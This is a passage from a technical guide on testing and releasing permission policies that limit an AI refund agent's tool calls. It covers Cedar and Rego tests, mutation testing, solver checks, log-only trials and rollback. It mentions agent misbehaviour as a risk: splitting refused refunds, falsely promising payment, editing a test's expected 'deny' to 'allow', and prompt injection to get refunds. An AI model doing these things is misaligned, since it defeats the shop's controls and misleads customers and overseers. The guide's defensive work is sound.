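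2. Send a marked forbidden call down each route. Use test accounts, so that nothing is lost if the check fails, and put a unique ID in the call. Confirm that the caller receives a refusal, that the log contains the ID with all the arguments intact, and that nothing happened at the destination.
3. Send a permitted call down the same route. Without this step, a broken check that refuses everything would pass.
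4. Stop the decision point and send both calls again. The permitted call is the more informative one, because only the missing decision can explain its refusal. The enforcement point has to log this refusal itself, since the decision point can't. Repeat the step with the decision point running but too slow to answer in time.
5. Restart the decision point, confirm that the permitted call works again, and compare the log with the script's own list of calls.

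For the refund agent, the main tests would look like this:

| Marked call | Decision point | Expected result | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $640 on a test order | Running | Policy refuses | Decision log; order still unpaid |
| Email a test mailbox that isn't the customer's | Running | Policy refuses | Decision log; mailbox empty |
| Call each of the nine other tools | Running | Policy refuses | Decision log; no effect in the shop's systems |
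| Connect directly from the agent's machine to the payment server | Running | Network blocks | Network filter's log; no entry in the decision log |
| Refund $38 on a test order | Running | Policy allows | Decision log; order refunded |
| Refund $38 on a second test order | Stopped | Gateway refuses | Gateway's own log; order still unpaid |

The last test needs a fresh order because the policy forbids a second refund on the same one. If the shop reused the first order, the gateway would refuse the refund even if it had somehow obtained a decision, so the refusal wouldn't show the gateway's fail mode.

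If a forbidden call gets through, the shop should close that route or put an enforcement point on it before the agent answers a real customer. A refusal that leaves no log entry also counts as a failure because, as with Oathpost's hook, the component that refused may never have consulted the policy and might let the call through next time.

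## Building the policy test suite

The acceptance procedure sends a few marked calls through the whole system to confirm that every route has a working check. Testing each limit in the policy this way would be slow. A policy test sends a request straight to the decision point, without involving the agent or its tools. It takes almost no time to run, so a team can have one for every limit that matters.

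### Requests with an expected decision

A policy test consists of a request, the facts that the rules need, and the decision the team expects. Here is one for the refund agent, in simplified notation:

```
{
  "name":      "refund of exactly $500",
  "principal": "refund-agent",
  "action":    "order_refund",
  "resource":  { "id": "order-1001", "refunded": false },
  "context":   { "input": { "amount_cents": 50000 } },
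  "expected":  "deny"
}
```

The expected decision comes from the support manager's job description, which says "under $500" and so excludes $500 itself. If a developer ran the policy and copied its decision into the test, the test would pass even if the rule was wrong.

This is a deny test because it expects a refusal. The agent is the right one and the shop hasn't yet refunded the order, so only the amount can explain the refusal. Deny tests can easily pass for the wrong reason. A test of the rule against second refunds proves nothing if the refund is for $640, because the limit would block it anyway. If `amount_cents` is misspelt, the permit rule errors, Cedar skips it, and the refusal looks correct. The best safeguard is to start with a call that passes an allow test and change one fact. The test can also check that Cedar reported no errors and returned the expected rule ID.

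Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source decision point with its own rule language, Rego. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* describes its built-in test runner. Tests are ordinary rules whose names begin with `test_`, and `with input as` supplies the request. The refund rule might look like this in Rego:

```
package refund

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.agent == "refund-agent"
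    input.action == "order_refund"
    input.amount_cents > 0
    input.amount_cents < 50000
    input.order.refunded == false
}
```

A separate file holds the tests:

```
package refund_test

import data.refund

base := {
    "agent": "refund-agent",
    "action": "order_refund",
    "amount_cents": 5000,
    "order": {"refunded": false}
}

test_refund_50_allowed if {
    refund.allow with input as base
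}

test_refund_500_denied if {
    not refund.allow with input as object.union(base, {"amount_cents": 50000})
}

test_second_refund_denied if {
    not refund.allow with input as object.union(base, {"order": {"refunded": true}})
}
```

The command `opa test` runs all three. Each deny test changes one field of `base`, the call that the allow test expects to succeed.

The suite should also test that refunds are denied for old orders without a `refunded` field. The Rego rule passes because a missing field doesn't equal `false`. The original Cedar policy fails, and of the two repairs described earlier, only the one that blocks the refund passes, so the shop can use this test to record which repair it wants.

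### Five deliberate errors

A passing suite shows only that the policy answers the tested requests correctly. Mutation testing, which Shaw applied to the code of Oathpost's enforcement points, can also reveal errors that a policy's tests would miss. Each mutant is a copy of the policy with one deliberate error, and a test catches that error if it passes on the original and fails on the copy.

Suppose a busy engineer at the shop writes four tests for the four-rule Cedar policy: allow a $50 refund, deny a $5,000 refund, allow `order_read`, and allow an email to the customer. All four pass. The engineer then makes five mutants:

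| Error in the mutant | Result with the four tests | New deny test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit becomes "at most $500" | Missed | Refund of exactly $500 |
| Refund limit dropped | Caught by the $5,000 test | Refund of exactly $500 |
| `order_read` permit also covers `order_delete` | Missed | Call to `order_delete` |
| Forbid rule deleted | Missed | Second refund on the same order |
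| Recipient condition dropped | Missed | Email to a stranger |

The starting suite catches one error in five. With the four new deny tests, it catches all five.

Only deny tests can catch these errors, because each error widens the policy. The mutant still allows every request that the original policy allows, so no allow test can fail on it. A test can reveal the error only if it uses a request that the mutant allows and the original policy denies. The starting suite caught one error, with its only deny test.

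Catching errors that narrow the policy requires allow tests. If the refund limit fell to $100, all eight tests would still pass, since the policy would still allow a $50 refund. An allow test at $499.99 would catch the change. A policy that refused everything would pass every deny test, so a suite needs both kinds. Missing deny tests are usually more urgent to add, since wrong permissions are harder to notice than wrong refusals.

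The eight tests also miss some policies that are too wide. They give the same results without the condition that excludes negative amounts, or without the later condition that limits `order_read` to the customer's own orders. Each of these conditions needs another deny test. A workable rule is to write one deny test for every condition, using a call just past its limit, and one for every tool the agent doesn't need. A script can generate the tool tests from the server's list of tools.

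### Why full coverage can miss four errors in five

Many teams judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of rules or lines that the tests use. Open Policy Agent's *How Do I Test Policies?* shows that OPA's test runner can list the lines no test reached. The runner can also fail a run whose coverage is below a chosen percentage.

The engineer's starting suite misses four of the five errors, even though it has full rule coverage, with each of the four rules applying to at least one request. Even the forbid rule is covered, because the $50 refund matches its scope and makes Cedar evaluate its condition.

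Condition coverage is stricter and requires each condition to be true in one test and false in another. The starting suite produces four of the six possible results. Adding the second refund and the email to a stranger would produce the other two, and the suite would then catch three errors. It would still miss the change to "at most $500", because the $5,000 test already makes the limit's condition false. It would also miss `order_delete`, which no rule in the correct policy mentions. Coverage only counts rules that exist, and a default-deny policy refuses most calls by having no rule for them.

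Martin and Xie, in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, measured this gap in 2007. They took 11 policies written in XACML, an older policy language based on XML, and made 906 mutants using 11 kinds of error. Three sets of machine-generated requests gave these averages:

| Set of requests | Requests per policy | Rule coverage | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 88.8% | 47.1% |
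| Subset of the random requests with the same coverage | 3.6 | 88.8% | 38.3% |
| Requests generated to reach each rule | 5.6 | 98.6% | 59.0% |

The set with the highest coverage also caught the most mutants, so coverage had some value. But requests that reached nearly every rule still missed about two in five mutants, and two sets with identical coverage differed by almost nine percentage points in the share they caught.

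The true catch rates are probably somewhat higher. Some mutants give the same decision as the original policy on every request, so no test could catch them, and Martin and Xie's tool couldn't identify them all. Such mutants may explain part of the worst result, a catch rate below 11% for changes to how rules combine. Cedar policies can't contain this error because the language itself sets how rules combine. But a team that copies its rules between products with different precedence, such as Claude Code and Docker, changes how those rules combine.

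### Permission errors in tests of the whole agent

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) examined how well tests of task completion also reveal permission errors. They used ten workflows in which several agents hand work to one another and each agent has allowed and forbidden tools. In a customer-service workflow, for example, one agent answers common questions and must not call `update_seat`, which belongs to the booking agent.

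The researchers made 1,084 mutants of these workflows and ran the agents 29,601 times, repeating each test three times and taking the majority result. They compared four suites:

- The smoke test covers agents within two handoffs of the starting agent, and the tools those agents may use.
- The random suite is a 10% sample of all the tests in the full suite.
- The task suite has one test that reaches each agent and one that uses an allowed tool, where the agent has any.
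- The full suite tests every agent, handoff and allowed tool, and also tries every forbidden pairing of agent and tool.

They counted a mutant as caught under three separate criteria:

| Suite | Different tools or handoffs (983 mutants) | Different outcome or order of steps (1,010) | Forbidden tool call succeeded (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Random | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
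| Task | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Full | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full suite was guaranteed a perfect score, because the researchers counted only mutants that at least one of its tests could catch. It is also much larger than the others. In the customer-service workflow, it has 13 tests, compared with five in the task suite and about one in the random suite. Some of the gap in scores therefore comes from the number of tests rather than their kind.

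Comparing errors within one suite avoids this problem. The smoke test caught every mutant that took away an allowed tool, but only 28% of those that removed a restriction. The random and task suites caught 19% and 20% of the removed restrictions. Removed restrictions are harder to catch because the agent carries on as before, whereas losing a tool makes it fail at its task.

In this study, removing a restriction didn't make the tool usable, because nothing permitted it either. Similarly, deleting a forbid rule from a default-deny policy changes no decisions if no permit rule contradicts it, so an ordinary policy test can't detect the deletion. The damage comes later, when someone adds a broad permit rule that the deleted rule would have overridden. A team can test for this by loading its policy with an extra rule that permits everything. The refund agent's policy would then still deny a second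 refund, but it would allow a $640 refund unless the shop has also written its limit as a forbid rule.

The last column of the table covers only errors that opened a forbidden tool. The three smaller suites caught just 40% to 56% of them because they depend on the agent making the forbidden call. After the question-answering agent gained access to `update_seat`, it used the tool in only some runs. A better-behaved model would try fewer forbidden calls, so these suites would be even worse at finding permission errors. A policy test avoids this problem by sending the forbidden request directly.

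Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran everything on one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and built the three smaller suites themselves to approximate common practice, so the exact rates may not carry over. The difficulty with removed restrictions probably will carry over, because it comes from what the agent is asked to do in the tests.

Tests of the whole agent are still needed to catch failures that break no permission rule. Suppose the policy blocks a $640 refund and the refund agent then emails the customer to say the money is on its way. The email goes to the right address, so the policy allows it.

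*AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) presents a Java framework that looks for such failures in recorded runs. One check covers tools and their arguments, another compares the agent's answer with what the tools returned, and a third examines the order of the calls. In an evaluation on 55 invented cases, each check alone caught 10 of the 30 faults. Together they caught all 30 and wrongly rejected none of the 25 cases without one.

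Gupta designed ten faults for each check, so these results show that the checks work as intended, but not how many real failures they would catch. The tests used no live agent. The check on answers relies on matching text such as "updated successfully", so it could miss the same false claim if it were worded unusually.

One of the 25 acceptable cases is a call with an extra argument that no rule mentions. A test suite that follows this pattern would miss the CC problem described earlier, unless its author had listed the CC field as forbidden.

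### Proving a limit for every request

Even a good suite tests only the amounts that somebody thought of. For a policy language as simple as Cedar, a solver can check every possible amount at once by searching for a request that breaks a stated property.

Take the property that the policy never allows a refund of $500 or more. The first step is to turn the rules for `order_refund` into a formula, with amounts in cents. The second is to write down what a violation would be:

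```
allowed   =  agent is refund-agent
             AND 0 < amount AND amount < 50000
             AND NOT refunded

violation =  allowed AND amount >= 50000
```

The solver then looks for values that make `violation` true. It finds none, because no amount is both below 50,000 and at least 50,000. This proves the property for every agent, order and amount, including those that no test covers.

If somebody changes the limit to "at most $500", the solver returns a counterexample with an amount of 50,000. The starting suite lacked a deny test for that amount. The colleague's rule for the monthly report permitted refunds of any size because it adds an alternative to `allowed` that doesn't check the amount. With that rule in place, the solver could return a refund of $640 as a counterexample.

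AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes open-source tools that do this for Cedar. They translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula about numbers, text and other data has a solution. AWS has proved the translation correct. If the analysis confirms a property, it holds for every possible request, and if the analysis reports a violation, at least one request breaks the property.

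The command-line tool compares two sets of policies. For each kind of request, it reports whether one set is equivalent to the other, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, which means that each allows something the other doesn't. The shop can use this to check its refund limit by writing a second policy that allows everything except large refunds:

```
permit (principal, action, resource);

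forbid (principal, action == Action::"order_refund", resource)
unless { context.input.amount_cents < 50000 };
```

For `order_refund`, the shop's real policy should come out as equivalent or less permissive. Either of the other results means the policy allows some refund of $500 or more.

Comparing a policy with its previous version helps with edits that are hard to judge by eye. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount that excludes limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The new version allows the discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused, even though an extra condition looks stricter. The comparison tool reports the new version as more permissive.

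The tool can also find faults within one set of policies. It flags permit rules that can never apply, such as one requiring a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", and permit rules that a forbid rule cancels completely. It also flags a permit rule that has no effect because a broader one already allows the same requests. With the colleague's monthly-report rule in place, the tool would flag the original refund rule for this last reason.

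AWS's AgentCore runs such checks whenever someone adds or changes a policy. According to *Policy create and update*, it compares the new policy with the schemas of the connected gateways and analyses it alongside all existing policies. For example, a rule fails if it names a tool that no gateway offers. By default, AgentCore rejects a policy if the analysis finds any problem. With the `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` setting, it accepts the policy anyway, so a reviewer should check which setting a team used.

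A solver can't tell whether $500 is the right limit. If an engineer types $5,000 in the refund rule instead, the policy still contains no contradiction, so the analysis reports no error. Comparing the policy with an earlier version would show that it had become more permissive, but the shop might have intended that. A person has to state the property that the analysis checks, just as they have to state the expected decision in a test.

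A proof about the rules also doesn't cover the facts they receive. Suppose `order_refund` takes its amount in dollars, but the policy is written for cents. The solver correctly proves that every permitted amount is below 50,000, which was meant to be $500, but the agent can refund $49,999. The policy tests pass too, because their amounts are also in cents. The marked $640 refund in the acceptance procedure would expose the error, because the gateway would send 640 to the decision point, which would permit the refund even though it exceeds $500.

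The proof also covers one request at a time, so it can't rule out the two simultaneous $320 refunds described earlier. Cedar's analysis can't handle Dogwood's rules about earlier calls, so those rules need tests that make several calls in order. In AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, one rule limits an agent to three attempted refunds per account in an hour. Tests for that rule should expect the third attempt to be allowed and the fourth to be denied. AWS warns authors to word such limits carefully, because a rule that blocks at "more than three" lets through one more call than a rule that blocks at "at least three", and that extra call is often the one the author wanted to prevent.

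### When a model writes the rules and the tests

Someone who doesn't know Cedar can ask a language model to write the policy. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* shows AgentCore turning a sentence about a refund agent with a $500 limit into a working rule. A model drafts the rule, then the validator and the solver check it. If they find a fault, the model tries again.

This catches invented tool names and contradictory conditions. It doesn't establish that the rule means what its author intended, and AWS leaves that judgement to the person who owns the document. Some sentences also can't be translated. Dogwood can't express a ban on weekend transfers, for example, because it can't look up the day of the week. The authoring tool puts such sentences in a separate list, and unless somebody reads it, the policy will go live without them.

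*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tested how well a model translates 372 access rules from English into Rego. With one plain prompt, 15.3% of the rules became policies that compiled, met style checks and passed an allow test and a deny test. A longer process, which split each sentence into parts and checked the result at several stages, raised this to 50.3%.

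Most of that difference arose because the plain prompt produced code for only 77 of the 372 rules. On those 77, the plain prompt succeeded 74.0% of the time and the longer process succeeded 90.9% of the time. Of eight rules that were supposed to deny something, the plain prompt wrote a proper deny rule for three. Of five rules that limited people to their own records, it included the limit in two. These numbers are very small, but each faulty policy compiled without an error. The longer process got seven of the eight and all five right, partly because it searched the English sentence for phrases such as "their own records" and checked that the code had a matching condition.

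Under default-deny, a missing deny rule does harm only after someone adds a permit rule that covers the same call. A missing condition in a permit rule is worse because it grants access immediately.

The tests in this system depend on the policy they check. A model proposes them from the same extracted parts that produced the rule. The program then adjusts the allow test until it meets every condition in the generated rule. If a proposed deny test happens to meet all the conditions, the program changes it to fail one. This repairs badly built tests, but it also lets a wrong rule shape the tests meant to expose it. The 50.3% is therefore a pass rate on the system's own tests, and some of the policies that passed may still not match the English. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this limit and plan to separate test generation from policy generation, perhaps by having a different model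 or a person write the tests.

Suppose a model writes the refund agent's email rule, omits the condition on the recipient, and then writes tests based on that rule. The test that allows an email to the customer passes, and coverage is complete. But there is no test for an email to a stranger, because the rule has no recipient condition. Mutation testing wouldn't reveal the omission either, since it treats the current policy as correct and can't remove a condition that was never there. The solver would find the mistake only if someone had stated that emails may go to nobody but the customer.

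Models and other generators may also tend to write overly broad rules, because a missing permission causes a visible failure. AWS says its IAM Policy Autopilot, which writes permissions for cloud applications, prioritizes functionality over minimal permissions, and AWS tells users to review the output. Allow tests can't detect excess permissions.

A person should therefore decide what each test expects. The support manager can do this without knowing Cedar, by listing calls in a table and writing "allow" or "deny" beside each one before anyone runs the policy. A model can turn the table into test code and suggest further calls, such as a refund of a negative amount, but the manager still decides whether each one should be allowed.

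The expected decisions need the same protection afterwards. A coding agent told to fix a failing test could succeed by changing "deny" to "allow" in the test file, so the manager should have to approve any such edit. Gupta similarly warns against automatically updating expectations from an agent's latest behaviour, because nobody could then tell an error from a change the team had approved.

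## Running the tests on every change and on live traffic

The support manager's table of expected decisions can stop a bad edit only if the tests run before the edit takes effect. The tests also have to run when the policy hasn't changed, because the calls an agent makes and the facts the rules compare can still change.

### What should start a run

| Change | What could go wrong for the refund agent | What to run |
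|---|---|---|
| Policy or schema | A new permit rule allows refunds of any size | Policy tests, comparison with the current policy, log-only mode |
| Tool definition | `email_send` gains a CC field | Schema validation, policy tests, marked calls |
| Model | The new model splits refused refunds into smaller ones | Behaviour tests |
| Prompt | An edit drops the instruction to tell the customer that a person will reply | Behaviour tests |
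| Identity system | The agent gets a new ID that no permit rule matches | Policy tests with fresh identity records, marked calls |
| Nothing announced | The provider updates the model under the same name | All of these tests, on a schedule |

A change of model doesn't affect the policy tests, because the decision point applies the same rules whichever model made the call. The exception is a system such as Sapien, where a model writes the policy.

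*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) also lists a major update to the documents the model consults as a trigger for retesting. If the refund agent reads the shop's help pages, a new page about returns could change which refunds it requests, even though the software hasn't changed.

Scheduled test runs are meant to catch changes that nobody reports. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday. The provider then updates the model without notice, the figure falls to 71% by Wednesday, and the team running the agent finds out from customer complaints. A nightly run could have caught the drop sooner. Changes to tools are easier to detect. A script can fetch each server's tool list every hour, compare it with a saved copy and start the tests if a name, description or argument has changed.

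### From seconds to weeks

The cheapest checks should run first, so that nobody pays for hundreds of agent runs on a policy with a typo in it.

1. Validate the policy against the schema and run the policy tests. This takes seconds.
2. Compare the new policy with the current one, by proof and by replaying logged calls. This usually takes less than a minute.
3. Test a running copy of the system, which can take minutes or hours.
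4. Run the behaviour tests, if the change could affect what the agent does.
5. Put the new rules in log-only mode on live traffic for days or weeks.

Policy tests are deterministic, so a single failure is enough to stop the release. Cedar's command-line tool runs them with its `run-tests` command. Each test specifies the expected decision, the rules that should produce it, and the number of rules that should fail with an error. The last two catch deny tests that pass for the wrong reason.

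### Tests of an agent that behaves differently each time

A behaviour test runs the whole agent. The shop might send the refund agent a request for $640 and check that, after the refusal, the agent tells the customer that a person will reply. The agent may do this nine times and promise the money on the tenth, so one run is weak evidence.

Bhardwaj's solution is to repeat each test and use three verdicts. The team sets a required success rate and calculates a 95% confidence interval from the results. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. If the required rate is 85%, then 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive, because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With the same 90% success rate over 200 runs, the test passes.

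Detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that this costs $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents on the most capable models. But the 7,605 runs in the paper's experiments cost only $227, about three cents each, and the cost for a short job like the refund agent's is probably closer to that.

A team can save money by checking the evidence after every run and stopping once the answer is clear. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. Another method compares patterns in the agent's runs, such as which tools it used and how many steps it took. It detected 86% of behaviour changes in a test where counting passes and failures detected none. A changed pattern isn't necessarily worse, so someone still has to review it.

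Teams should switch off any setting that reruns a failed test and accepts the first pass. If a test allows three attempts, an agent that behaves correctly only 70% of the time will pass it 97% of the time.

Behaviour tests are also a poor substitute for a rule. Bhardwaj recommends capping them at 30 runs per scenario in an ordinary release pipeline. An agent that never splits a refund in 30 runs could still do so almost 10% of the time.

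### Finding the calls that would change

A change-impact comparison looks for every request on which the current and proposed policies disagree. Newly allowed requests are the main security concern, while newly refused ones can cause outages.

The solver described earlier can make this comparison for all possible requests and is fast enough to run on every edit. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that queries about a set of eight example Cedar applications took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The queries revealed possible mistakes in three of the applications.

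The comparison also catches access that an edit removes by accident. In an example from AWS, a developer makes a photo-sharing policy easier to read by moving the restriction on private files into a forbid rule. The new rule also stops people from viewing their own private photos.

A team that uses Cedar's command-line tool to automate the comparison has to check the tool's printed output. In version 4.11.1, the `implies` command can check whether the current policy already allows everything the new one would. If it doesn't, the command prints "DOES NOT HOLD" and a counterexample, but still exits with the code for success. A release script that checks only the exit code would approve the wider policy. Each run covers only one action, so the shop needs 12 runs, one for each tool.

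Many agents also hold cloud credentials, whose permissions the Cedar policy does not cover. For these permissions, AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a paid check that tests whether an edited policy grants new access.

#### Replaying logged calls

A solver may return a request that nobody would ever make. Replaying logged calls through both policies produces real examples, which are easier to judge. Suppose the shop proposes to raise the refund limit to $700 but exclude orders more than a year old:

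| Logged call | Current policy | Proposed policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $38 on a recent order | Allow | Allow | No change |
| Refund $640 on a recent order | Deny | Allow | Newly allowed |
| Refund $45 on a two-year-old order | Allow | Deny | Newly refused |
| Refund $820 on a recent order | Deny | Deny | No change |

Uber built such a tool for its internal systems. An accidental policy change on an important gateway had earlier stopped Uber Eats customers from modifying their orders. The tool replays 30 or 90 days of accesses, depending on the type of policy, and produces a report in about 30 seconds. It evaluates each access under both the current and proposed policies, because the logged decision may come from an older policy. A reviewer can also test several pending changes together.

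The refund agent would need a more detailed log than Uber's. To save space, Uber keeps only the distinct combinations of who acted, what they did and what they acted on, so a $38 refund and a $640 refund on the same order would become a single entry. Uber's tool also can't yet evaluate rules that depend on attributes, such as the amount or the customer's address.

Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* has a similar gap. It marks the result as unknown when a condition prevents it from evaluating an access attempt. It also fails if there are more than 5,000 log entries for the past 90 days, and a system with 100,000 calls a day would reach that limit in just over an hour. The shop should therefore store the full query that the decision point received, including the facts from its own records.

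Uber starts a replay automatically only when a change removes access. Such changes are about 10% of the total, and Uber acknowledges that many of the others could grant more access than their authors intended. An agent's owner should run a replay for both kinds of change, although replay is weaker at finding excess permissions because a log contains only the calls that somebody tried to make.

#### Testing the running system

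*Detecting Access Control Misconfigurations with Change Validation* (Xiang, 2021) measured how much replay can miss. Its test programs, called ACTESTs, check the behaviour of a whole system instead of its policy file. An ACTEST runs the system in isolation with the old configuration and then with the new one, sends the same requests each time, and lists those with different results. Both runs use production data, but the ACTEST changes only copies of the files.

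Xiang tried this on 193 public Docker images (packaged copies of software) for five popular web systems, such as WordPress and Drupal, treating the official image as the old configuration and each third-party image as the new one. The tests found 874 changes that opened up access, and Xiang classified 168 of them, in 72 images, as new misconfigurations. Maintainers had confirmed 25 and fixed 19 at the time of writing. Xiang counted a change as a misconfiguration only if it matched a known type of vulnerability, so some of the other 706 may also be dangerous.

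In one Drupal image, an administrator had blocked public access to files ending in `.sql`, but a copy of the database ended in `.sql.gz`, so it stayed public. In a MediaWiki image, an added extension included a test page that could let outsiders run code on the server. Adding a tool server to an agent carries the same risk if a permit rule covers all of the server's tools.

In a second experiment, Xiang randomly changed permissions in copies of five real systems and compared two sources of test requests: old logs and generated combinations of users, actions and resources.

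| System | Period covered by the log | Changed results found by replay | Found by generated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Wikipedia | 18 years | 739 of 930 | 930 |
| Company's web proxy | 1.4 days | 0 of 4,861 | 4,861 |
| University course site | 1 year | 242 of 303 | 303 |
| Research centre's site | 3 years | 106 of 710 | 710 |
| Research group's site | 1 year | 19 of 178 | 178 |

None of the 10 million requests in the proxy's log revealed a changed permission. Generated requests revealed every change because they covered every combination of the users, actions and resources on Xiang's lists. A team with incomplete lists would find fewer changes.

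The shop can generate requests in the same way. For `order_refund`, it would need only 36 requests to cover every combination of six amounts, three states of the `refunded` field (true, false and missing) and two kinds of order (the customer's own and someone else's).

Xiang also tried to speed up the tests by stopping each request after the server's general access check. This missed all the changes in the Wikipedia copy and about half in three other systems, because these systems make further checks later. Tests of the refund agent should likewise continue past the gateway if the refund system has its own limits. With a more careful shortcut, four of the systems took less than 10 minutes to test and the Wikipedia copy took 1.2 hours.

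### Log-only mode, step by step

In log-only mode, the decision point evaluates a new rule on real calls and records the result without applying it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how this works in AgentCore, where each rule is a separate "policy" with its own mode.

1. The team creates the rule with its mode set to `LOG_ONLY`. If it leaves the mode out, the rule is active immediately.
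2. A call arrives, and the decision point decides it using only the active rules. The gateway enforces that decision.
3. The decision point also evaluates the new rule on the same call and works out whether the decision would have been different with the rule active.
4. Every call that the rule matches adds one to a counter named `LogOnlyMatches`. If the decision would have changed, the call also adds one to `LogOnlyDecisionFlips`.
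5. The team examines the flipped calls in the gateway's traces, which it has to switch on beforehand, and decides whether each change is right.
6. If the team is satisfied, it sets the rule to `ACTIVE`, which takes effect within a few seconds.

Suppose the shop wants to lower its refund limit from $500 to $200. It should test a log-only rule that forbids refunds of $200 or more. A log-only permit rule with the lower limit would never flip a decision, because the active rule already allows every refund the permit rule would match. With the forbid rule, a $38 refund wouldn't match, and a $300 refund would count as both a match and a flip. A $640 refund would count only as a match, since the policy already refuses it.

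A third counter, `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete`, shows when the decision point did not fully evaluate the log-only rules. If it keeps rising, a flip count of zero may be wrong.

#### The other setting called LOG_ONLY

AgentCore uses the same name for a setting on the connection between the gateway and the whole policy engine. When that setting is on, the gateway doesn't apply any decision, so even a rule whose own mode is `ACTIVE` can't block a call. The setting is useful for observing a new policy before launch, but while it is on, the refund agent could pay $640 or use any of its nine unneeded tools.

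The mistake is easy to overlook because every rule is listed as active and the log contains the expected refusals. After each release, a team should check the gateway's configuration and send a marked forbidden call. If the log records a refusal but the call takes effect, the gateway isn't enforcing the policy.

### How much zero flips can prove

Suppose the shop puts a new forbid rule in log-only mode and sees no flips in 3,000 calls. If the true flip rate is *p* and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

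```
(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%
```

A quick way to get this bound is to divide 3 by the number of calls. On a system with 100,000 calls a day, a rate of 0.1% allows 100 wrong refusals daily.

| Calls observed with no flips | Upper bound on the flip rate | Wrong refusals still possible per 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
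| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Only relevant calls should count towards the total. If the new rule concerns refunds and only 60 of the 3,000 calls were refunds, the flip rate among refunds could still be as high as about 5%.

The calls also have to be independent, and calls from the same ticket usually aren't. If the 3,000 calls came from 100 tickets, it is safer to treat them as 100 observations. The rule could then still affect about 3% of tickets.

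The calculation is different when the count is above zero. For example, three wrong refusals in 3,000 calls give an observed rate of 0.1% and an upper bound of about 0.26%.

### What log-only mode can't reveal

**Unused permissions** produce no flips. The colleague's rule for the monthly report permits refunds of any size. If the agent is instructed to leave large refunds to the support team, it may not request one during the trial, and the rule will look harmless. AWS describes a sustained count of zero as a sign that activating the rule won't block current traffic. That is true here, but the rule would still let a customer obtain a $640 refund later by injecting an instruction. The solver would find the problem without such a request.

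**Rare events** may fall outside the trial. A two-week trial has only about a 15% chance of including an event that happens on one day each quarter. A product recall might bring hundreds of legitimate refunds on old orders, and the proposed one-year limit would block them. The team should write tests for such events instead of waiting for them.

Some attacks may be missing from live traffic because nobody has targeted the agent yet, or because attackers will change their methods once the rule is active. Deny tests have to cover these missing attacks.

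Log-only mode also can't show how the agent would react to a refusal, because the call goes ahead. If the rule were enforced, the agent might try again or split the refund, so there could be more refused calls than flips.

AgentCore also evaluates each log-only rule with the active rules but without the other log-only rules. Suppose the shop adds a discount tool, with one new rule that permits it and another that forbids discounts above 20%. While both are in log-only mode, the forbid rule never changes a decision, because no active rule permits the tool. Once both are active, the forbid rule may block many calls. Replaying logged calls against the complete proposed policy avoids this problem, as long as the log includes attempts to use the new tool.

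### When to block a release

Zhou recommends deciding in advance which results will block a release, since otherwise even well-designed tests may have no effect. For an agent that handles money, the pipeline should block a release in any of these cases:

- A policy test fails, or a check stops with an error or doesn't finish.
- The new policy allows a kind of call that the current one refuses, and the policy's owner hasn't approved that specific change.
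- A behaviour test fails. Bhardwaj's release procedure sends inconclusive results to a person, who can order more runs or accept the uncertainty.
- The log-only trial has flips that nobody has examined, incomplete evaluations or too few relevant calls.

An urgent restriction can skip the log-only trial. If customers are exploiting the $500 limit, the shop may want to lower it within minutes. The solver can first confirm that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused, so the main risk is that it refuses some legitimate refunds.

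### When to roll back

Some faults will appear only after release. Uber releases policies gradually, one zone at a time, but warns that a bad policy can still reach every zone if the team has set the rollback triggers wrongly or the traffic during the release doesn't reveal the fault.

The triggers should differ for the two kinds of error. If the new policy widened access, a single refund of $500 or more justifies an immediate, automatic rollback. A rise in refusals should alert a person instead, because rolling back would let the refused calls through again, and some of them may be the ones the change was meant to stop.

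A team can also lose track of the policy in force if someone edits it outside the pipeline. Xiang's second tool, P-DIFF, infers the policy from access logs and reports apparent changes. In tests on five real systems, it detected 76% to 100% of the changes, and 89% of its reports were correct on average.

The safest way to roll back is to restore the whole previous version of the policy, because returning a single permit rule to log-only mode takes access away from the agent, and returning a forbid rule may give it more. Putting the whole engine in log-only mode would end wrong refusals fastest, but it would also remove every limit on the agent.

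Restoring the old policy doesn't reverse the calls that have already run. The shop should replay the calls made since the release through the restored policy, list those it would have refused, and have the support team check each payment and email on the list.

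## How permissions widen without being noticed

A release pipeline compares each new policy with the one in force, so approvers judge one change at a time. An agent's access can still grow a long way through changes that each looked reasonable when they were made. This gradual growth beyond what the agent's task needs is called scope creep. Wang and colleagues describe it in products that let users click "always allow" or authorise a whole session. Each click widens the agent's limits, and none of the 21 production systems they examined has a principled way to both widen and narrow them.

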